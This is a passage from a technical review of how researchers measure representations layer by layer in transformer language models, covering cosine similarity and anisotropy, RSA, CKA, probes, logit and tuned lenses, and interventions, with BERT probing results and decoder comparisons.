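# Layer-wise profiles of representational alignment in transformer language models

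## How similarity is measured layer by layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It has a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, that researchers can record and compare. A depth profile is a curve that plots one such comparison layer by layer. The comparison can use input-side measures, which track how closely the activations match the words, grammar or meaning of the text so far, or output-side measures, which track how closely they match the coming prediction. Representational alignment is the degree to which two sets of representations arrange the same items in the same way. It is unrelated to aligning an AI system's aims with human ones.

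Researchers often read such curves as evidence that the early layers take in the words, the middle layers do the main computation and the late layers prepare the output. The strength of this evidence depends on the similarity measure, because some common measures can produce a hump in the middle of a profile for reasons that have little to do with computation.

### From token to prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). An embedding matrix gives each token a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the model as a series of additions to this vector. The running total is called the residual stream. It has one vector at each token position, which every layer reads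 and adds to.

A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. Its components, called heads, read from the vectors at earlier tokens and write to the vector at the current one. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position by itself. It passes the vector through a wide bank of artificial neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, and adds the result back. If $h_\ell$ is the vector that reaches layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything that layer adds, then

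$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

This architecture constrains the representations at both ends of every profile. Before the first attention block, the vector at a position contains only the embedding of its own token and, in some models, a code for the position, so it has no information about the surrounding words. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a "zero-layer" transformer, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. At best, such a model can learn which token tends to follow which, for example "Obama" after "Barack". At the other end, the unembedding is a single matrix multiplication, so the last vector must already contain the prediction in a form that one multiplication can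 extract.

Similarity to the current token starts high and similarity to the prediction ends high, regardless of what the model does in between. The two curves may well cross near the middle, but the crossing alone is not a finding. The shift from resembling the current token to resembling the prediction could be gradual or sudden, or it could pass through layers that resemble neither. To compare models of different sizes, researchers usually plot similarity against relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the number of layers.

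### Cosine similarity and crowded directions

The simplest way to compare two activation vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it.

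Cosine similarity is misleading when all the vectors share a large common component. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about .98, almost entirely because of the shared 10s, which carry no information about how the two items differ. Centring removes the shared component by subtracting the mean of the vectors. Here the mean is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Any two distinct vectors have a cosine of −1 after their own mean is subtracted, so this exact value is partly a result of using only two vectors.

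Activations in transformer language models tend to crowd into a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured it as the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors were evenly spread. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to nearly 1 in the last layer. Raw scores can therefore mislead. A cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of the same word seems high, but if random pairs average 0.99, the two occurrences are less similar than a typical random pair. To correct for this, the paper computed the random-pair average separately for each layer and subtracted it from that layer's raw scores.

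Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the sum in the formula above to measure how much each dimension contributes to the crowding. In four early transformers, a few "rogue dimensions" contributed most of it. In two late layers of XLNet, one dimension out of 768 supplied about 99% of the expected cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the recomputed cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. They also set individual dimensions to zero, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and found that the rogue dimensions did not have a dominant effect on predictions.

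Earlier work had found that late layers matched human judgements of word similarity poorly. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, representational quality held up across all layers. The apparent decline in late layers was mostly due to the use of cosine as the similarity measure.

Cosine similarity can be especially misleading in the middle layers. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports an average cosine above 0.85 between random activations at mid-depth across five model families, though one model, XGLM-4.5B, dips to 0.57 partway through. In the middle of such a model, any two texts will look similar, whether or not they are translations of each other. One possible cause is massive activations, a small number of extremely large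 values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that these emerge at a particular layer and then keep almost the same direction through the middle layers, whatever the input.

The size of the problem varies between models, however. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine between the last-token activations of different prompts of about 0.2 in a Llama model and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change across layers. No single correction works for every model, and a raw cosine profile is nearly uninterpretable without a random-pair baseline.

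Raw cosine can also understate how similar two layers are. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, fed GPT-2 a sequence of 512 random tokens and found that the cosine between the embedding layer and every later layer was close to zero. The cosine could be this low even if the whole embedding survived, because the average length of the vectors grew about 11-fold by layer 1 and 110-fold by the last layer. If the first layer leaves the embedding $h_0$ intact and adds a vector at right angles to it, the cosine between $h_0$ and the sum $h_1$ is $\|h_0\|/\|h_1\|$, or about 1/11 (.09). Under the same assumption, the cosine at the last layer would be about .009.

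### Comparing arrangements

Cosine similarity also requires both vectors to have the same coordinates, so it cannot compare activations with a grammatical description, or two models of different widths. Comparing how each representation arranges a set of items avoids this problem. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes the general method, which is to show two systems the same inputs, record a measurement from each, and use a function to score how well the measurements agree.

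Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, came to the study of neural networks from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and even species. For each representation, one lists the distance between every pair of items. One then correlates the two lists. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in one representation and $e_{ij}$ the distance in the other, the Pearson version is

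$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(e_{ij}-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(e_{ij}-\bar e)^2}}.$$

A small example shows how the method separates input from output. Take four prompts:

- A: "two months from January" (answer: March)
- B: "two months from May" (July)
- C: "six months from January" (July)
- D: "six months from May" (November)

The input distance between two prompts is 0.5 if they differ in only the number or only the month, and 1 if they differ in both. The output distance is 0 if their answers are the same and 1 if they are different. Prompts B and C differ in both the number and the month but have the same answer, so their input distance is 1 and their output distance is 0. The distances for the two layers below are invented.

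| | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD | Correlation with input | Correlation with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | .5 | .5 | 1 | 1 | .5 | .5 | 1 | −.63 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −.63 | 1 |
| Early layer | .4 | .5 | .9 | .9 | .5 | .4 | .98 | −.62 |
| Late layer | .8 | .9 | .9 | .1 | .8 | .9 | −.58 | .99 |

The early layer arranges the prompts by their wording and the late layer by their answers. The negative correlations add little information, because the input and output distances in this set of prompts correlate at −.63, so a layer that matches one must correlate negatively with the other. An intermediate score does not show that the arithmetic happens in that layer, since a layer that merely held traces of both descriptions could have a similar score. For example, averaging the early and late rows pair by pair gives a result that correlates at about .19 with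 the input and .61 with the output.

The depth of an RSA peak also depends on how the experimenter collects the activations. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) used RSA to compare the geometry of 5,000 nouns inside each of eight instruction-tuned models with that model's own responses in word-association tasks. Agreement peaked in early-to-middle layers when prompts directed the model to a word's meaning, but at a later layer when activations were averaged over many natural sentences.

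Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, follows the same idea with dot products in place of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put the activations for $n$ items into a matrix $X$ with one row per item, do the same for the other representation in $Y$, and subtract the mean from every column. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

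where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The link with RSA lies in the numerator. It equals the dot product of two item-by-item tables, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, each of which records how similar every pair of items is. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, and it runs from 0 to 1.

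Rotating all the activations leaves $XX^{\top}$ unchanged, and uniform scaling cancels between numerator and denominator, so neither affects CKA. Stretching some dimensions more than others does change it. Kornblith and colleagues intended this sensitivity. They prove that any index invariant to all invertible linear transformations gives the same score to all representations with at least as many dimensions as items, provided the items are linearly independent. Such an index would be useless for comparing activations with thousands of dimensions on a few hundred prompts. However, CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions. These can include rogue dimensions, since centring removes their large means but not their large variances.

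Because every layer of a transformer has the same width, its layers can be compared with a simpler measure than CKA. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) compared CKA with "sample-wise" cosine, which computes the cosine between each input's vectors at two layers and averages over inputs. The two measures followed the same trend in DeiT-S, a transformer that classifies images. They diverged in a simple nine-layer network without residual connections, where CKA failed to track either cosine or the accuracy of the last layer's classifier when applied to earlier layers. When residual connections were added, the two measures agreed again. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that layers that only add to a running total are unlikely to rotate it.

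This agreement does not show that raw cosine is reliable. Jiang and colleagues centred their features first, and their main test used an image model, so their result is compatible with the GPT-2 finding of Song and Zhong, who did not centre their features. Jiang and colleagues also assume, following theory on residual networks, that a vector travels in a straight line from its starting point to its end point. Under that assumption, geometry alone makes its cosine with the final layer rise at every step, so a smooth rise in a profile does not single out any layer as responsible for the output.

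### Probes and lenses

RSA and CKA score whole arrangements. A linear probe tests for one property at a time. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations at one layer, while the language model itself stays frozen:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b).$$

Training a new $W$ and $b$ at each layer gives a profile of accuracy across layers. High accuracy shows that a linear readout can recover the label, but not what information the readout relies on. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on the activations of a programming prompt, before the model has written any code, to predict whether the first attempt will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicts this better than chance, so a probe can appear to detect the model's foresight when it is only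 detecting prompt length.

Output-side profiles need no labels, because the model comes with its own readout. The logit lens applies the unembedding $W_U$ to an intermediate layer, as though that layer were the last:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model itself applies before unembedding. The formula is equivalent to setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. This logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it fails on some other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits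 at most layers. The corresponding gap between the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger was under 0.01 bits.

The tuned lens corrects for the fact that layers may encode the same thing in different ways. Each layer gets a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$, together called a translator:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

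Belrose and colleagues train the translator to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The target is the model's own output rather than the true next word, so learning facts about language that the model lacks does not reduce the translator's training loss.

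The choice of lens can shift the layer where a prediction first appears by a large fraction of the network's depth. On one passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens produced sensible guesses at earlier layers. A flat stretch in a logit-lens profile may therefore mean that the prediction is absent, or only that it is represented in coordinates that do not match the unembedding. The tuned lens might instead show a prediction too early, because its trained translator can use information that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions that most affected the lens and deleting them from the model. Deleting these directions also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output. The later Jacobian lens replaces the trained translator with the average linear effect of a layer's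 activations on the final layer. Other profiles measure how many dimensions the activations occupy, without comparing them to anything else.

### Present, used, computed

The measures so far only observe the model, whereas interventions change something in it to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. For example, the model might process "two months from January" with one vector taken from its run on "two months from May". Steering adds a chosen direction, the steering vector, to the activations to push the model towards a concept or an answer. Ablation removes a layer, a component or a direction to see what the model loses.

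For any peak in a depth profile, the two kinds of experiment together provide evidence about whether the information is present at that layer, whether the model uses it, and whether the model computes it at that depth.

A successful probe, with proper controls, answers only the question of presence. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far presence and use can diverge. They took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, they ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Of the top 200 on each list, only 22 appeared on both. They then ablated a set $S$ of features by subtracting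 each feature's direction $d_i$, weighted by its strength $f_i$:

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i.$$

Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features did change the probe's own reading, so much of what the probe detected made little difference to the model's answers. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrows to about 12% against 8.5% when the rankings come from one half of the data and the test from the other, and the experiment covers a single layer of a single model.

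Other models show the same split. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear readouts recover a word's broader category in all four models studied, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they find only weakly control the model's word predictions. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full activation vector scores at ceiling at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. Interventions along a related direction have their largest effect early in the network, at layer 5, which the probe's flat profile could not identify.

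It is also hard to tell what the model uses the information for. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that when a probe recovers a future event in a story, the model may be anticipating the event, or it may hold information that helps with the current word and happens to correlate with what comes later.

Even an intervention with a strong effect does not show where the model computes its answer. Replacing the embedding of "January" with that of "May" before layer 1 should change the answer to "two months from January", although the model has not yet calculated anything. This problem is general because information that a layer adds to the residual stream persists until another layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues observe. A few heads and neurons do appear to specialise in deletion. Information that layer 3 adds can remain in the stream for twenty layers, and at each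 one probes can detect it and ablation can disrupt it.

Locating a computation requires comparing the residual stream on either side of a layer. An experimenter can show that the answer is missing from the stream below the layer and present above it, or can remove the layer's own addition, $F_\ell(h_\ell)$, while leaving the rest of the stream unchanged, and show that the answer no longer forms. Both tests can mislead, because a linear probe may fail below a layer when the information is present but not linearly decodable, and removing any one layer may not stop a computation that is spread over ten.

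## Probing for grammar, meaning and word identity

The idea that a model's layers process language in stages goes back to probes on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT is trained to predict words that have been replaced by a mask token, using the context on both sides. Models that use context in both directions are called encoders. GPT-2 and almost all current chat models are decoders, which use only the text before the word they predict.

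Older language software worked as a pipeline of separate programs, each using the output of the one before. Given "Maria sold the car to Ford but kept her keys", the first program would tag "sold" as a verb. The next would parse the sentence and find that "the car" is the object of "sold". Later programs would label Ford as an organisation (named-entity recognition), identify Maria as the seller (semantic role labelling) and link "her" to Maria (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

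### Two ways to average depth

Tenney and colleagues froze BERT and trained a probe for each task. The probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence, such as "sold" and "the car", and predicts a label for them. Its input is a weighted sum of all the layers, and it learns the weights together with the classifier. Apart from an overall scale, the input for task $\tau$ is

$$h_\tau = \sum_{\ell} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_\ell, \qquad s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau),$$

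where $a_\tau$ holds one trainable number per layer. The weights sum to 1, so they give each task an average depth, its centre of gravity:

$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell} \ell \, s_\tau^{(\ell)}.$$

The second measure uses a series of probes. The first sees only the embeddings (layer 0), the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full stack. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is $\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)})$, and the task's "expected layer" is the average depth of these gains:

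$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell \, \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}.$$

The two averages can be far apart, as in this invented example of a four-layer model. If the cumulative probes score 80, 88, 91, 92 and 92 as layers 0 to 4 become available, the gains are 8, 3, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is 17/12, or about 1.4. The full probe might still put weights of .05, .10, .20, .40 and .25 on the same layers, for a centre of gravity of 2.7. Most examples become solvable early, but the later layers hold the information in a form that suits the probe better.

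The same gap appeared in the 24-layer BERT-large. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues. Conclusions about what the middle layers do depend heavily on whether one looks at the gains or the learned weights.

On average, the tasks followed the order of the old pipeline, with part-of-speech tagging first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Individual sentences often departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the 12-layer BERT-base identified "toronto" as the thing smoked by layer 2 or 3, but its entity label changed from a place to an organisation (the sports team) only across layers 3 to 7, so the semantic role was settled before the entity label.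 In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the part-of-speech label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, the entity label changed from a date to an organisation in layers 4 to 5, and the role of the one doing the blacking out emerged in layers 6 to 9.

An average depth also depends on which sentences are included. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the expected-layer analysis on BERT-base and sorted the examples by context length, the distance between the words that a label involves. For coreference, semantic roles, dependency parsing and relation classification, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts. Dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than named-entity recognition within every band of context length. But parsing appeared to come later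 when the entity examples all had context lengths of 3 to 5 tokens and the parsing examples all had context lengths of 9 or more.

Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths. There are 5,040 possible rankings, so the order is far from arbitrary, but it varies too much to assign a task to a layer. Part of the apparent progression from grammar to meaning was a progression from short to long distances.

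Probes on one layer at a time give different results. According to the review *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), studies with different tasks and methods widely agree that syntax is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. Hewitt and Manning, for instance, reconstructed the depth of words in the syntax tree best from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large, relative depths of roughly .5 to .8. The review also describes directly conflicting results for parts of speech, which Liu and colleagues recovered best from the middle layers. The results are partly compatible, because a property can become mostly readable at layer 3 but be easiest to read at layer 7.

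### Forgetting the input, forming the output

Probes for grammar need text labelled by linguists. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, instead measured how much information each layer contains about the input token and the token the model should output. They trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture, data and initial parameters but three different objectives. One model predicted the next token from left to right, one predicted masked tokens as BERT does, and one was the encoder of a translation system.

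Their measure was mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Estimating it requires counting how often each pair of values occurs, which is impossible with raw activations because almost every vector is unique. Voita and colleagues therefore collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors, and replaced each vector with the label of its cluster. If $c$ is the cluster and $t$ the token, then

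$$I(c;t) = \sum_{c,t} p(c,t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,t)}{p(c)\,p(t)}.$$

With two equally common words and two clusters, the mutual information between word and cluster is 1 bit if each cluster contains only one of the words, because the cluster then identifies the word. It falls to about 0.28 bits if each cluster is an 80–20 mixture, and to zero if each is 50–50.

In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. This fits the training objective, since much of what identifies the current token does not help predict the next one. The translation encoder lost far less information about the current token. It makes no predictions itself, and the decoder needs information about the exact source words to produce the translation.

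In the masked model, information about the input token fell through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction. The recovery is possible because the measurement follows a single position, which can regain lost information from its neighbours through attention. A whole layer cannot regain information about the input that the previous layer lost.

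The training procedure may explain why a masked model discards a word that it must later produce. Of the positions chosen for prediction, 80% get a mask, 10% get a random token and 10% keep the original token. A word visible at one of these positions is therefore wrong half the time, so the model has to check it against the context. To separate input from output, Voita and colleagues looked only at randomly replaced tokens. With depth, information about the false input token fell and information about the correct token rose.

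The mutual information estimate relies on clustering vectors by distance, so the directions with the largest variance dominate it, as they dominate CKA. A fall in the estimate means that word identity no longer determines which vectors lie close together, but a trained probe might still recover the word. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate from finite samples, and they checked their account with canonical correlation analysis, which scores how well a linear map can relate two sets of vectors. Kornblith and colleagues' objection to such measures does not apply here, because the tokens (more than 100,000) far outnumbered the dimensions (512). The change between consecutive layers shrank steadily with depth in the translation encoder, but not in either language model. Two models with different objectives also differed much more than two runs of the same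 objective from different random starts.

These results make it harder to extend the BERT pipeline to a model like GPT-2. In a masked model, information about a visible word's identity is weakest in the middle layers, whereas in the left-to-right model it declines from the first layer to the last.

### Probes that learn the task

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can also score well by memorising a tag for each word if it can identify the word from the activations. Its accuracy would then reflect its training more than any grammar in the activations.

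In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to test whether a probe is memorising words. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 real part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. The assigned tags carry no grammatical information, so a probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

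Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, which predates BERT and has two recurrent layers instead of a transformer stack. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons was barely more accurate on real tags, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons left accuracy on real tags at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the usual method of restraining a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

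The control task also reversed the ranking of ELMo's two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy comes from easier access to word identity. The same bias could distort a transformer's layer-wise profile. In models whose lower layers identify the current word best, any property that correlates with word identity will appear to be encoded early.

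*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they give each word one fixed tag, whereas real tags depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). The best possible model for a control task only memorises, so the two tasks differ in more than the presence of grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity is misleading. Its method, which uses a trained prompt to get tags from the language model, scored a surprisingly high 74.5% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper had pointed the opposite way. The order of tasks by depth also changed with the probing method. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a different safeguard, which penalises a probe's complexity by counting the information needed to transmit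 both the probe and the labels.

### Readable but unused

Even a perfectly selective probe would show only that a property is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT-base and measured how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier $W_1$ to read the property, then applied a projection $P_1$ to every vector to remove the directions the classifier used, so that $W_1 P_1 h = 0$. A second classifier could often still find the property in what remained, so they repeated these steps until a new classifier did no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

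Deleting many directions damages a model whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions. In the second, they gave the model back the correct label and retrained the output stage, to test whether the missing property accounted for the damage. The table shows the results for the 768-dimensional vectors from the last layer. With the words visible in its input, BERT reproduced 94% of them before any removal.

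| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) | Word prediction after property removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
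| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, yet removing that information made word prediction slightly better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (.085), although six data points can support only a weak conclusion. The dependency result is the least informative. Removing dependency information lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions out of 768 did almost as much harm, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 74%. The result for coarse part of speech is clearer, because removing it lowered accuracy by 28 points more than the random control did, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back fully.

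The loss of accuracy varied by part of speech. With the target word masked, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one set of examples, BERT's predictions for "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final".

All these removals took place after the last layer, so they test only what the output stage uses. Elazar and colleagues then removed properties one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. With visible words, removal reduced accuracy most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points for part of speech and 31 for entity type. The entity result fits the pipeline, but the part-of-speech result contradicts it, because tagging is supposed to come first.

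Removing information from a late layer may look more harmful only because too few layers remain to recover it. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. After removal from higher layers, they fell 17 to 46 points short. Early grammatical information could therefore matter a great deal even if removing it has a small effect, because later layers may be able to infer the part of speech again from the word's identity, if that is still represented.

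Masking the target word removes that shortcut, and doing so changed the profile. Part of speech now mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, even though probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. Entity type mattered most at layer 4. Phrase boundaries, which the output stage did not use when words were visible, had their largest effects at layers 5 to 7, although deleting information about where a phrase starts had little effect in absolute terms. This is modest evidence that the middle layers of BERT use phrase structure. The results also show that the layer where a probe reads a property best reveals little about where that property has its effect. The number of deleted directions varied between layers and properties, so the heights of these curves are not strictly comparable.

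### From BERT to current decoders

The 2019 order cannot transfer unchanged to a decoder. In "Maria sold the car", a decoder's vector at "Maria" does not depend on "sold", so no layer at that position can establish that Maria is the seller. BERT's revision of "today" in "china today blacked out" depended on words to its right. A decoder has to make that revision at a later token, so a probe applied only to "today" will miss it.

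Work on grammar in BERT still supports a bottom-up order. *Derivational Probing* (2025) traced how syntax trees form across the layers of BERT-base and BERT-large. Small structures such as subjects, objects and prepositional phrases tended to appear in lower layers, and the structure of the whole sentence appeared last in every set of sentences.

For decoders, the best-supported part of the older account is the decline of word identity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained classifiers at every layer of 25 language models, in six languages, to recover the dictionary word, which "walk" and "walked" share, and the inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. The dictionary word became harder to recover with depth, as in Voita and colleagues' left-to-right model. Inflection stayed recoverable throughout, so this part of grammar is not confined to a particular stage.

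The broadest recent test covers meaning. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed five encoders and five much larger decoders, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, for 58 properties of English words. Most of the properties came from psychological studies in which people rated words, for example on how pleasant or concrete they are, or responded to them in timed tasks. The probe was a regularised linear regression that predicted a word's score from its vector. The vectors came from three sources: the word alone, the sentence "What is the meaning of the word…?", and an average over 50 natural sentences.

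With the averaged vectors, frequency and other facts about a word's usage were most readable in early layers, while concreteness and emotional tone were most readable in later ones. To compare models, Tikhomirova and Wulff computed an average depth for each property, weighting each layer by how much better it performed than the worst layer. The resulting property orders correlated above .30 for every pair of models and above .70 for some pairs of the same type. The broad trend from word form to meaning therefore extends to current decoders. The finer 2019 sequence remains untested in those models because the 58 properties include no parse trees, semantic roles or coreference. Many of the properties also overlap. For example, frequent words tend to be familiar and learned young.

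Averaged vectors kept 80–90% of their peak score through large parts of the network, whereas words presented alone gave sharper and later peaks. Changing the context affected the profiles about as much as changing the model. A narrow peak may therefore result from how the experimenter presented the word.

Tikhomirova and Wulff also report that the final layer was never the best for any property in any model. The evidence that late layers are weak is convincing for decoders, where the last fifth of the layers contained under 1% of the best layers on both the raw score and a version corrected for chance. The evidence is less clear for encoders, where the last fifth contained 7% of the best layers on the corrected score but 30% on the raw score, which is more than the 20% an even spread would give.

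The correction may explain part of that difference. It subtracts the score of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control, memorising cannot help this probe, because the test words are new to it and their ratings are random. The shuffled probe always did worse than guessing the average, with scores between −.58 and −.01, so subtracting them raised the result. A layer can therefore get a higher corrected score because its shuffled probe overfits noise more.

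Decoders more often concentrated these properties in intermediate layers, with steeper declines towards both ends, and Qwen3-32B had an especially sharp middle peak. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that this could reconcile the early pipeline results, which came mostly from encoders, with later reports of a semantic peak at mid-depth in decoders. However, individual models differed more from one another than the two types did. Using a geometric measure that needs no labels, *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) even found a later turning point in decoders. Across 31 models, the main directions of the activations changed course most sharply at an average relative depth of .56 in encoders trained to produce text embeddings, but .78 in base language models.

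*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also finds a gap between the syntax a model encodes and the syntax it uses. Syntactic probing results don't explain how well the models perform on tests of particular grammar rules. A model whose activations yield an accurate parse may therefore be no better at choosing the grammatical sentence than a model whose activations yield a less accurate one.

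## Embedding quality and dimensionality across depth

Researchers can turn each layer's activations into a text embedding, a single vector that represents a whole sentence or document. Measuring how well these embeddings work across many practical tasks tests a layer more broadly than a grammar probe does. In language models, the best embeddings usually come from intermediate layers. This could be because the middle layers do the main computation, or because the last layer has specialised in predicting the next token.

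### Thirty-two tasks at every layer

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored every layer of decoders (Pythia and Llama 3), an encoder (BERT) and a state-space model (Mamba). Mamba predicts the next token, as a decoder does, but carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention.

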